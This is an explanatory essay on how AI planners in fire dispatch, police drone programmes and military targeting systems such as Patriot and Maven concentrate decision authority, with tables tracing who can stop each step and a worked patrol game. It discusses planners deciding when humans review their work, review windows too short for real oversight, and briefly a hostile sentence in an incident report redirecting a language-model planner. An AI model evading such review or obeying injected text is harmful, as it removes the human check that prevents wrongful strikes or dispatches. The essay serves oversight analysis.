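# Concentrated decision authority in AI-directed sensing and response systems

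## What a single planning system decides

Police forces, fire services, coastguards and armies have more places to watch than cameras and drones to watch them with, and at busy times they have more calls than people to send. For most of their history, human dispatchers, watch officers and commanders decided where to send people and equipment. Software now does part of this work. A planner is the software that decides or proposes where sensors and responders go and what they do next. A responder is anyone or anything that goes out to act, such as an officer, an ambulance crew, a drone or a robot.

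The equipment is spreading quickly. By February 2026, over 1,000 American public safety agencies had received the waivers they need for "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a drone flies to an emergency call ahead of the crew, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry wants a single operating system that would recommend battlefield decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command, Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*.

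Decision authority is concentrated when one planner, rather than separate people or systems, decides what to watch, whom to send, and when to ask a person. Handing over the decision of when to ask probably changes the most, because the planner then also controls how much of its own work anyone checks.

### One warm patch, step by step

Suppose one planning system controls a city's cameras, drones and fire crews, and a thermal camera detects a warm patch on a warehouse roof.

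The planning system receives images from several hundred cameras, along with emergency calls, weather data and the position of every crew. An engineer may have decided years ago where a particular camera points, but a planner that can turn the camera or replace its feed with another makes that decision again every minute.

Detection software then scores the image and issues an alert if the score is above a cut-off. In this example, the alert gives an estimated 40% chance of a fire. Staff in the control room never see warm patches that score below the cut-off, so they can't tell from the screen if the cut-off is badly set.

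Next the planner ranks the alert against other incidents, such as a car crash that certainly happened but hurt nobody, or a swimmer who may be in trouble. The ranking depends on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so someone had to specify in the software how much worse a drowning is than a burnt warehouse. That judgement affects the ranking whether or not the night shift knows about it.

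At 40%, it often makes sense to find out more. Sterling Heights, Michigan, keeps drones at three docking stations and can launch one in as little as 20 seconds. Firefighters there can assess a call before they commit equipment, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). But while the drone hovers over the warehouse, it can't search for the swimmer.

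Say the drone's pictures raise the estimate to 85%. The planner picks a responder, weighing the nearest engine's short drive against the cover its district loses when it leaves. It then either dispatches the engine or escalates, passing the decision to a person. One common-sense rule is to set an escalation threshold and require the planner to ask a person when its estimated probability of being right falls below it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the trade-off behind any such rule: interrupting people takes time and drains their attention, while acting without them risks irreversible errors.

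The crew arrives and finds a faulty ventilation unit. That result goes back into the system, and the planner may score warm patches on that roof lower in future. This feedback is mostly useful, but it comes only from places where the planner sent something. A district that it rarely watches will produce few confirmed incidents, which can look like a good reason to keep watching it so little.

In a conventional control room, a camera operator, a call-taker, a drone pilot, a dispatcher and a duty officer might hold these decisions between them. Each can catch a colleague's mistake, and each handover can lose time and information. Joining the decisions makes most sense where they depend on one another. A dispatcher with one engine left would like a drone's view of the warehouse before sending it, and a dispatcher who can't launch the drone has to ring someone who can. Military software is moving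 the same way: with the US Maven Smart System, an operator can select an AI-detected target and compare the available strike assets in one interface, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

### Seeing, proposing and deciding

Three quite different arrangements can use the same control-room screen. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person at the desk does nothing.

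Decision authority is the power to have a decision carried out unless someone else steps in. If a planning system holds it, a fire engine leaves the station even when the person at the desk does nothing. With decision support, the system only proposes an action, and the proposal lapses unless a person accepts it. A shared picture, which armed forces call a common operational picture, shows everyone the same map of people, vehicles and incidents, and leaves it to them to start any action.

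Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can either support an operator's decision to fire or have the authority to fire on its own. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, describes the two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

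Technical ability is also separate from permission. As Foster points out, a program that can delete a database does not have permission to do so for every purpose. A planner with a data link to the fire station can dispatch an engine, but it may do so only within the authority the fire service has granted it.

Officials usually describe new military systems as decision support only. The US Department of War describes its Agent Network as a set of AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little step-by-step direction) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. It states that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. Part of the difficulty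 is that an arrangement can shift from supporting decisions to having authority over them while its official description stays the same.

### How support became authority over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

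The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer detected the Tornado and compared its flight path with the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Engineers had defined that profile very broadly to cover the many types in use worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land matched it. The system sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of an onboard power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew's screen displayed a symbol for a missile heading straight at them. They had about one minute to respond, and they fired, as the rules of engagement permitted.

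So people made the decision, at least formally. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has described it as having "automated operations" with "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The override gave this crew the power to change or stop the planner's decisions.

The crew could refuse to fire but had no reason to. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little training on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no view of the wider airspace. Refusing would have meant risking their lives on the chance that the screen was wrong. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path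 changed, but the crew could not have known that.

Hawley puts more of the blame on the Army's habit of running Patriot in automatic mode, while the Ministry of Defence describes a crew that chose to launch. The disagreement matters less because, in Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated" whatever mode it is set to.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant it as preparation, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order allowed them to fire, and the first available launcher fired an interceptor. It found no missile and hit a US Navy F-18.

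Machines may still warrant authority in some settings. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight certain successes and one probable. The trouble was that a largely automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attack was operating among some 41,000 friendly flights, roughly 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very rare misidentification was likely to happen eventually. The Air Force took the authority back by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so in Hawley's view the decision "took Patriot out of the fight".

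The Tornado shootdown is also weak evidence against joining systems together, because the Board of Inquiry thought a better view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The battery had an override, but it needed more shared information about the airspace and more time.

People have less and less time to review what an AI system recommends. US Army leaders describe their aim for AI in command as "human decisions at machine speed" (U.S. Army, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that a person may have the last word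 and still lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. The same argument applies in a fire control room, where a dispatcher who gets a new proposal every few seconds and has no separate view of the incident will end up pressing accept.

### One machine or one commander

Armies have always concentrated authority in people. In the 2003 war, a four-star American general held overall command from Qatar, another general ran the air campaign from Saudi Arabia, and the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Patriot units. None of the three decided to shoot at the Tornado. A commander can attend to very few cases, so the actual decisions fall to staffs and crews, who filter, question, delay and occasionally ignore orders from above. This friction is frustrating, but it also acts as a check on the people at the top.

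A single planning program can decide for every battery or police district at once, and it can send orders to a drone without going through anyone who might object. Its mistakes also repeat wherever it runs. Any Patriot battery that used the same broad missile profile and received no reply from the same aircraft would have produced the same warning. But a single rule also treats similar cases alike at any hour, and an engineer who finds a fault can correct it everywhere in an afternoon, which is faster than retraining a thousand duty officers.

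Concentration of command and concentration of planning need not go together, since one commander can use several planning systems and one planning system can serve several separate commanders. But the two may be starting to happen together. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen argues that small staffs working with AI agents produce better options faster than large traditional staffs, but insists on having people who can verify recommendations and take control if networks fail. A smaller staff also has fewer people who can tell the commander when the system is wrong.

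### Two meanings of escalation

Soldiers and diplomats use "escalation" for the widening of a conflict through more violence, heavier weapons or more countries. A planner can cause this kind of escalation by failing to escalate in the other sense, which is to pass a decision to a person. Suppose a planner near a disputed border sends an armed drone for a closer look at a parked lorry. It may be 99% sure about the lorry, far above any threshold below which it would have to ask a person, but that confidence doesn't indicate how the neighbouring army will react to an armed aircraft coming towards it.

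### What kind of software does the planning

Optimisers are the simplest kind of planner. Engineers supply the tasks, responders, travel times and limits, along with a formula for scoring outcomes, and the program searches for the assignment with the highest score. Anyone can read the formula to see what the program maximises.

Software can learn a policy, which is a rule for turning situations into actions, without an engineer writing it. The software works through a great many simulated incidents and receives a numerical reward for good results. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) describes a two-layer version in which a manager program learns to set goals for worker programs. The manager receives its reward based on the overall result, while the workers receive theirs for meeting the goals.

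Language models, which learn from text and can follow written instructions, are the newest candidates. Given a goal in ordinary words, such as keeping a harbour secure overnight, a model can split it into tasks, hand them to other programs and revise the plan as reports come in. Foster places such software at the far end of a scale that starts with fixed procedures, where each step along the scale leaves more of the behaviour to take shape while the system is running. This makes testing harder, because an inspector can examine a fixed rule in advance but not a plan that a model will write during an incident. Foster would let the model propose actions freely and put the hard limits in a small, separate mechanism that blocks forbidden ones. Language models also process incoming material in the same way as instructions, so a hostile sentence in an incident report could redirect one.

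The number of programs in a system is a poor indicator of how concentrated its decision authority is. In the contract net protocol, a 1980 method that Moore recounts, a manager program announces a task, other programs bid for it, and the manager alone decides which bidder gets it, even though dozens may take part.

### An invented port

A simple made-up port, with made-up numbers, can illustrate all of these decisions. It has two zones. A successful break-in is worth 10 to an intruder in Zone A and 5 in Zone B, in arbitrary units. The port has one patrol officer, who can be in one zone at a time, and one drone, which has a 60% chance of detecting an intruder in the zone it is watching. A single planner positions the drone, sends the officer and chooses which alerts the two reviewers in the control room examine. The intruder may have been watching the port's routine for weeks.

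## Finding out who decides in military and police systems

In the invented port, we know from the description that the planning software decides. The two reviewers can reject an alert on their screen, but they can't ask about an alert that the software never showed them. In a real control room, a visitor can't rely on job titles, manuals or sales brochures to find out who could stop a drone from taking off.

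### Questions to ask at every step

A public body can find out who decides by tracing one recent incident through the logs, from the first camera image or phone call to the responder's arrival. For each step, it should ask who can start the step, who can change it, who can stop it, how long they have, and what happens if they do nothing.

Inspectors can best answer the last question by experiment. During an exercise, they can ask the operator to leave the controls alone, then watch whether the software's proposal lapses or the drone takes off anyway. They should repeat the test in every mode, because settings can combine badly, as they did before a Patriot battery hit the American F-18.

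Finding everyone who can change a step takes more research. An operator may be able to swap one drone for another, while an engineer elsewhere sets the cut-off for alerts and a contractor can replace the detection software overnight. The record should include all of them, even those who never enter the control room.

Decision time should be measured from the moment a person has enough information to judge a proposal to the moment when refusing it no longer makes a difference. If a dispatcher has 30 seconds to cancel a launch but the video takes 25 seconds to load, the dispatcher has only five seconds to decide.

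Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has a list of nine questions for anyone adding AI to a decision. According to Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a transcript of a talk Stanley gave in March 2026, the list starts with "What is the decision?" and goes on to how people make it today and how much human input the new tool removes. The questions are sensible for speeding up a decision, but none of them is about who can stop it.

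### Maven, from camera to strike

The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for finding targets and organising strikes on them. According to *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley's (2026) testimony to a congressional subcommittee, the system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video.

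Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS takes that number from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. It doesn't measure how current or accurate the sources are.

Computer-vision software searches satellite and drone images for objects such as vehicles and draws a yellow box around each possible target. Human analysts remain responsible for checking these labels. In Stanley's demonstration, an operator moves a detection onto a "target board" with three mouse clicks. The software then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could carry out a strike. Users can adjust what the ranking favours, such as fuel, arrival time or how well the munition suits the target. In this case, the top match was 4 minutes and 23 seconds away. The operator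 can order the strike and follow its effects from the same interface.

According to Defense One (2026), Maven's main functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. People in separate jobs have traditionally done this work. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) outlines the usual American process. A commander produces options for particular scenarios, drawing on a database of thousands of possible targets that an intelligence directorate maintains. The database includes "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" chooses suitable munitions, and a lawyer gives legal advice. Humans still select every target, but the job of an analyst or weaponeer may have changed from assembling a proposal to receiving one ready-made.

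Many organizations also help develop the software. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. At least 21 companies took part, and a contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped suppliers during the work. When changing weather made one detection algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. The soldiers therefore had some power to change a step, although they depended on the developers to do it.

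In the version Probasco studied, a strike request goes to the chain of command for approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. Commanders also distinguish between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

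The time available for review is a weaker point. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts it at over 170. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible. Media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its findings. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, the mistake was probably in the database well before anyone had a strike to approve, and a few more seconds of review at the approval stage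 might not have caught it.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Maven's damage assessment only partly does this. The demonstration ended with a target more than 95% destroyed, but that figure does not show whether it was the right target.

### After a person approves

Much of what happens after a target is approved can now run without people. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publication Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026. They described a system in which a person approves a target and the software makes the remaining connections from sensor to weapon. In one example, the software sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, directly to an aircraft's fire-control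 computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet.

Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes that a human stays in the loop and that the armed forces choose how much to automate, within legal limits. Because she is describing her own company's product, her statement is decent evidence of what the software can do but much weaker evidence of which features any military has enabled.

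In the aircraft example, the pilot can still prevent the strike by doing nothing. If the weapon were an armed drone that fired on receiving the message, the soldier's tap on the tablet would be the last human decision needed. The strike would then go ahead unless someone aborted it, which would require a separate way to do so and enough time and information to use it.

Palantir maintains that sending coordinates to a fighter jet is not the same as releasing a munition. But when Manson asked General Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army commander, whether Maven was a weapons system, Donahue replied "Oh, absolutely", and said that "all this stuff will become automated", according to Hvylya, citing an article in WIRED. Calling Maven a weapons system could bring stricter testing and oversight, but what the pilot knows matters more for finding out who decides. A pilot who sees only coordinates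 has little basis for refusing them, much like the Patriot crew with a missile symbol on its screen.

The table below sets out who decides in Maven. A dagger (†) marks an inference from how the software works.

| Step | Who can start it | Who can change or stop it | Time available | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Commanders and intelligence staff† | The same staff, and engineers who connect the feeds† | Continuous | Existing feeds keep arriving† |
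| Flagging a possible target | Detection software | Analysts can reject the label; developers can alter the software | Unclear | The label leads to no strike† |
| Nominating the target | An operator | Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders can object† | Varies with the target† | The target stays off the board† |
| Ranking weapons | Recommendation software | The operator can adjust the criteria or choose another weapon | Minutes for the whole sequence in the demonstration | The recommendation lapses† |
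| Approving the strike | An operator sends the request up the chain of command† | The commander with approval authority† | "Exceedingly small" for reviewing targets, according to Feldstein | No strike† |
| Sending the order | An operator, or software after approval | A pilot can decline to release; other weapons need an abort control† | Possibly seconds† | A pilot's inaction prevents the strike; a fully automatic weapon would fire† |
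| Assessing damage | Analysts and software | Analysts† | After the strike | Mistakes may go unnoticed† |

A person formally holds decision authority for most of these steps. The order after approval is an exception that deserves attention, because a change in settings could move authority there without changing what the approving officer sees.

### Where Maven's figures come from

Probasco wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. This is a single finding, which CSIS quotes and which CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, repeated in July 2026.

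Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. The Scarlet Dragon exercises begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco gives no error rate beside the staffing figure and does not explain there how the two cells were compared. Firing at practice targets also can't show whether a cell would mistake a civilian building, such as a school, for a military target. A fair comparison would have to check whether the 2,000 people in Iraq did work that the 20 in the exercise left to others.

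Still, a large saving is plausible, because putting the data in one place could give analysts much more time to think. According to CSIS, Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it.

Commanders could also use the saved time to handle more targets. Army leaders hoped Maven would help units make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision, about as long as the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire at the Tornado.

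In the war in Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These numbers don't show how many targets were correct, or how much of the increase was due to Maven and how much to having more aircraft, missiles and prepared targets. They also don't show how long anyone had to consider each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel and planners can prepare targets long before a war.

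In testimony, Stanley said that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. These claims could both be true if they describe different parts of the process. A public body should ask any vendor making such a claim when the timing starts and stops, and whether human review happens in between.

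Feldstein's more basic objection is that militaries are using these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, but the systems don't determine whether more strikes bring a war closer to success. Someone still has to decide that, and the target board won't show the decision.

### A permanent programme and a new drone command

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. He also moved oversight of it to Stanley's office and called AI-enabled decision-making the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers across the armed services, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield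 Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command already used the system by then.

The number of Maven users has since grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the services had no formal training because Maven was not yet a program of record. Permanent funding may help, but it could also make a weak arrangement harder to replace.

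A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and a platform for command and control are "two fundamentally different things", and wanted to see how far the Pentagon would take Maven from the first to the second. That shift is already under way in Europe. Stanley told Congress in May that US European Command was turning Maven into a "unified, AI-powered command and control capability" to replace its older common operational picture. This is a reason to fill in the table again, though it doesn't prove that software there can order a strike by itself.

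Command over military drones may also become more concentrated. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the Pentagon's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial operating capability. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will set up a component command.

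The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and integrate them into the joint force. This concentrates authority in a headquarters, and the mission statement does not assign targeting decisions to a planner. But one headquarters buying for every service could spread the same software, with the same default settings, much faster than several would.

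Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. A drone unit's chain of command could therefore change before the law does, leaving a month-old authority table out of date.

### The same software in allied hands

NATO allies use Maven too, according to CSIS. They can't simply copy the American table, since Palantir lets each military decide how much to automate. Janes understands that some European forces are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically and carrying out a strike.

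Probasco found that Maven can also restrict data and change the interface according to a user's role or security clearance. This feature helped NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. It makes sharing secrets much easier, but an allied officer might approve a strike without access to all the intelligence behind it. An ally should run the test using its own officers' accounts, because a demonstration on an American account could be misleading.

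Ukraine's planned operating system for battlefield decisions raises the same issue on a larger scale. One table would not be enough, because a front-line drone operator and a general could see recommendations from the same software but have very different powers to refuse them.

### Police drones and real-time centres

American police departments increasingly fly drones from a central room, sometimes alongside a real-time centre where staff watch live feeds and pass information to officers. St. Petersburg, Florida, has 14 drones working with its real-time centre (Police1, *'You're not going to outrun a drone'*, 2026). San Francisco has centralised its pilots and can also launch drones from mobile sites (Lawrence, *How SFPD connects drones, ALPR and its RTIC*, 2026). By July 2026, Los Angeles had been running a pilot drone programme for nearly a year (ABC7 Los Angeles, *LAPD chief describes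 how police have been using drones as first responders*, 2026).

In Tucson, Arizona, the police and fire departments have started a one-year trial with two drones, one on each side of the city. The drones launch from dispatch and a remote pilot flies them, while 911 dispatchers get a live view before crews arrive, according to Focal News' *Tucson's new dispatch-launched drones aim to cut response times and guesswork* (2026). Dispatchers can watch without having control, so a dispatcher who spots something behind a building may still have to ask the pilot to move the camera.

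The decision about where a drone goes can begin even earlier. Orlando sends drones to high-priority 911 calls, according to WFTV's *Drones join Orlando Police Department’s response to high-priority calls* (2026), so whoever sets a call's priority has considerable influence over the drone. That might be a call-taker with a checklist, or software that reads a gunshot sensor. Orlando's police chief says safeguards address privacy concerns. An inspector checking these safeguards would want to know who can stop a flight or switch off the camera once the emergency is over.

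Orlando's drones flew more than 900 times between October 2025 and June 2026, the chief said, according to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026), or between three and four times a day. A person could comfortably decide on each launch at that average rate, though several calls may arrive at once.

The table for police drones combines details from several cities, so a department would need to replace them with its own. A dagger again marks an inference.

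| Step | Who can start it | Who can change or stop it | Time available | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a call | A call-taker or dispatch software† | A dispatcher or supervisor† | Until the drone launches† | The first priority stands† |
| Launching the drone | Dispatch staff or a pilot† | The pilot or a supervisor† | As little as 20 seconds to launch in Sterling Heights | A manually launched drone stays in its dock† |
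| Flying to the scene | A remote pilot, with some automatic flight† | The pilot† | Two to three minutes expected in Tucson | Depends on the flight software† |
| Watching the scene | Pilots, dispatchers and centre staff | The pilot moves the camera; policy limits its use† | Until the flight ends† | The camera may keep recording† |
| Sending or recalling crews | A dispatcher† | A dispatcher or supervisor† | Until the crew arrives† | A crew already on its way keeps going† |

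In the cities with remote pilots, the drone is mostly a fast camera under human control. The arrangement in the last row affects the savings that departments hope for, because even if the drone's video shows that a reported fire is a barbecue, the fire engine keeps going until someone sees the video and recalls it.

Departments and vendors supply nearly all the performance figures, and the figures measure different things. The 20 seconds FireRescue1 reports for Sterling Heights is the time to launch. Tucson's two to three minutes is an expected arrival time for a programme that has only just begun, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). In Oceanside, California, a police pilot programme halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026).

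Oceanside's is the most useful of the three, because it compares performance before and after. But it comes from a department announcing an expansion, and a buyer would need to know whether response time was measured to the arrival of the drone or of an officer. Suppose a drone reaches a call in two minutes and a patrol car in eight. Counting the drone's arrival cuts the response time by three-quarters, but a person who needs a bandage still waits eight minutes. The drone's early view may still be valuable, since it can show officers what to expect or that nobody needs to come. Departments should publish both arrival times.

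The least settled question is how many drones one person can safely handle. Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, argues that more reliable aircraft and autonomous flight could let agencies expand without adding an operator for every drone (Lawrence, 2026, *5 changes that will define the next generation of DFR*). This is a vendor's forecast, and it doesn't include a tested ratio of drones to operators for busy shifts.

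A higher ratio of drones to pilots would change who decides. A pilot with one drone can watch it all the way to the scene, but a pilot with four must choose which one to watch while software flies the other three. If that software also chooses which video to show the pilot, it has begun to decide when a person is consulted, even though every drone still has a named pilot. A department should repeat the hands-off test whenever it changes the ratio, on a busy night with all the drones in the air.

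## Allocating sensors, drones and officers

Once a public body knows who can launch a drone or recall a crew, it can check whether the planner sends drones and crews to sensible places. Much of this check is arithmetic, and anyone can work through a small example on paper before signing a contract.

### From an objective to a plan

Allocation starts with an objective, the quantity the plan should minimise or maximise. An ambulance service could minimise the average wait, which favours the busy town centre, or the longest wait, which moves crews towards the villages.

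The resources and limits come next. They include the number of officers and drones, battery life, the distances between sites, and the areas where drones may not fly. Some limits are physical and others are policy. Listing the two kinds separately helps because the service chose its policy limits, such as four drones per pilot, and may have to defend them.

The program then searches for the best plan within those limits. It can usually find the exact answer for a few dozen sites, but large problems are much harder. *Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities* (Khatim and Arief, 2026) tested three scenarios with 5,000 sites and 500 possible command centres. In two of them, an exact solver failed to finish within an hour. An approximate method took under three minutes, but its plan cost about 14% more than the exact solver's in the one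 scenario where the two could be compared. A planner that reassigns a whole city's crews every few seconds is therefore probably approximating, and a buyer should ask how much worse its plans tend to be than the best ones.

The planner also has to randomise if someone may be studying the plan to evade it. When an alert arrives, the planner revises the plan, moving a responder if the expected benefit outweighs the loss of coverage elsewhere.

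### Where one officer should stand

A security game is a model in which a defender commits to the odds of patrolling each target, and an attacker learns those odds and picks the target with the highest expected gain. Game theorists call this leader-and-follower structure a Stackelberg game. For example, an attacker who watches the hypothetical port for weeks can work out that the officer spends two nights in three in Zone A, but not which zone the officer is in tonight.

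For simplicity, the port loses whatever the intruder gains, which is 10 in Zone A or 5 in Zone B. An officer in the right zone always stops the break-in. If the officer is in Zone A with probability p, an intruder can expect 10 × (1 − p) from Zone A and 5 × p from Zone B, and will choose the larger.

The port's expected loss is lowest when the two zones are equally attractive to the intruder. If p is the probability that the officer guards Zone A, this means 10 × (1 − p) = 5 × p, so p = 2/3 and the expected loss is 3.33, whichever zone the intruder picks. Always guarding Zone A, the richer zone, would lose 5, because the intruder would go to Zone B. An even split would also lose 5 on average, because the intruder would go to Zone A and find it unguarded half the time.

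The answer depends on the two values being accurate. If the loss from a break-in in Zone B is actually 8, the two-thirds plan loses 5.33, whereas a plan based on the correct value would lose 4.44.

### Adding the drone

Assume for now that each of the drone's detections deters, so that 60% of intruders in the zone it is watching leave with nothing.

The simplest way to add the drone is to give it the same two-thirds rule and draw its zone independently of the officer's. The loss falls to 2.67, but the drone and the officer cover the same zone on five nights in nine, leaving the other zone unwatched.

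With better odds, separate draws can reduce the loss to 1.67 at best, by keeping the drone permanently in Zone B and putting the officer in Zone A five nights in six. One joint plan reduces the loss to 1.33. It makes a single draw each night, sending the officer to Zone A two times in three and the drone to whichever zone the officer is not in.

| Plan | Officer in Zone A | Drone in Zone A | Loss if the intruder picks A | Loss if the intruder picks B |
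|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone, even split | 1/2 | No drone | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Officer alone, best odds | 2/3 | No drone | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Both use two thirds, separate draws | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Best odds with separate draws | 5/6 | Never | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| One draw, always different zones | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The last improvement comes entirely from coordination. Under the joint plan, the officer is in Zone A two thirds of the time and the drone is there one third of the time. If the port kept those odds but drew the two positions separately, the officer and the drone would sometimes be in the same zone, and the loss would go back up to 2.67.

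Coordination of this kind requires a shared plan, but not a single planner with authority over everything. An officer and a drone pilot would get the full benefit if they opened sealed copies of the same plan at the start of a shift. There may be other reasons to have a single planner.

The joint plan's loss depends heavily on the deterrence assumption. If only half of detected intruders leave, the drone's 60% counts as only 30% and the loss is 2.33. If intruders learn to ignore the drone, the loss returns to 3.33 despite the money spent on the drone.

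### Warnings and bluffs

A drone can't arrest anyone, so an intruder needs a reason to flee from it. In *Strategic Coordination of Human Patrollers and Mobile Sensors With Signaling*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2018) built a model for placing patrollers and sensors jointly, in which the sensors can signal to intruders. They proved that solving it is NP-hard, so exact methods can become impractically slow as the number of sites grows.

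*Evolutionary Approach to Security Games with Signaling* (Żychowski, Mańdziuk and colleagues, 2022) describes the order of play in a security game set in wildlife parks. The defender sets the probabilities of where patrollers and drones will be, then draws their actual positions. The poacher picks a target. A drone that spots the poacher notifies the patrollers and can also switch on its lights to warn that someone is coming. A patroller in a neighbouring area can arrive in time to stop the attack. If nobody has seen anything, patrollers may move to a neighbouring area for another chance to find the poacher. A poacher who notices the lights can flee, in which case neither side gains or loses.

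The lights are sometimes a bluff, and nobody is coming. In the port example, suppose an intruder in Zone A stands to gain 10 and would lose 20 if caught. If two in three warnings are bluffs, the expected gain from carrying on is 10 × 2/3 − 20 × 1/3 = 0, so the intruder gains nothing by staying. If the share of bluffs is any higher, the intruder does better by ignoring the lights. Warnings can therefore include up to two bluffs for each real response. A police force would also have to decide whether it is willing to mislead the public in this way.

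Missed detections affect when drones should signal, as well as how often intruders are caught. If a drone lit up only after a detection, an intruder under a dark drone could conclude that nobody had noticed. According to Żychowski and colleagues, earlier work on the same game found that drones should occasionally signal without having detected anyone.

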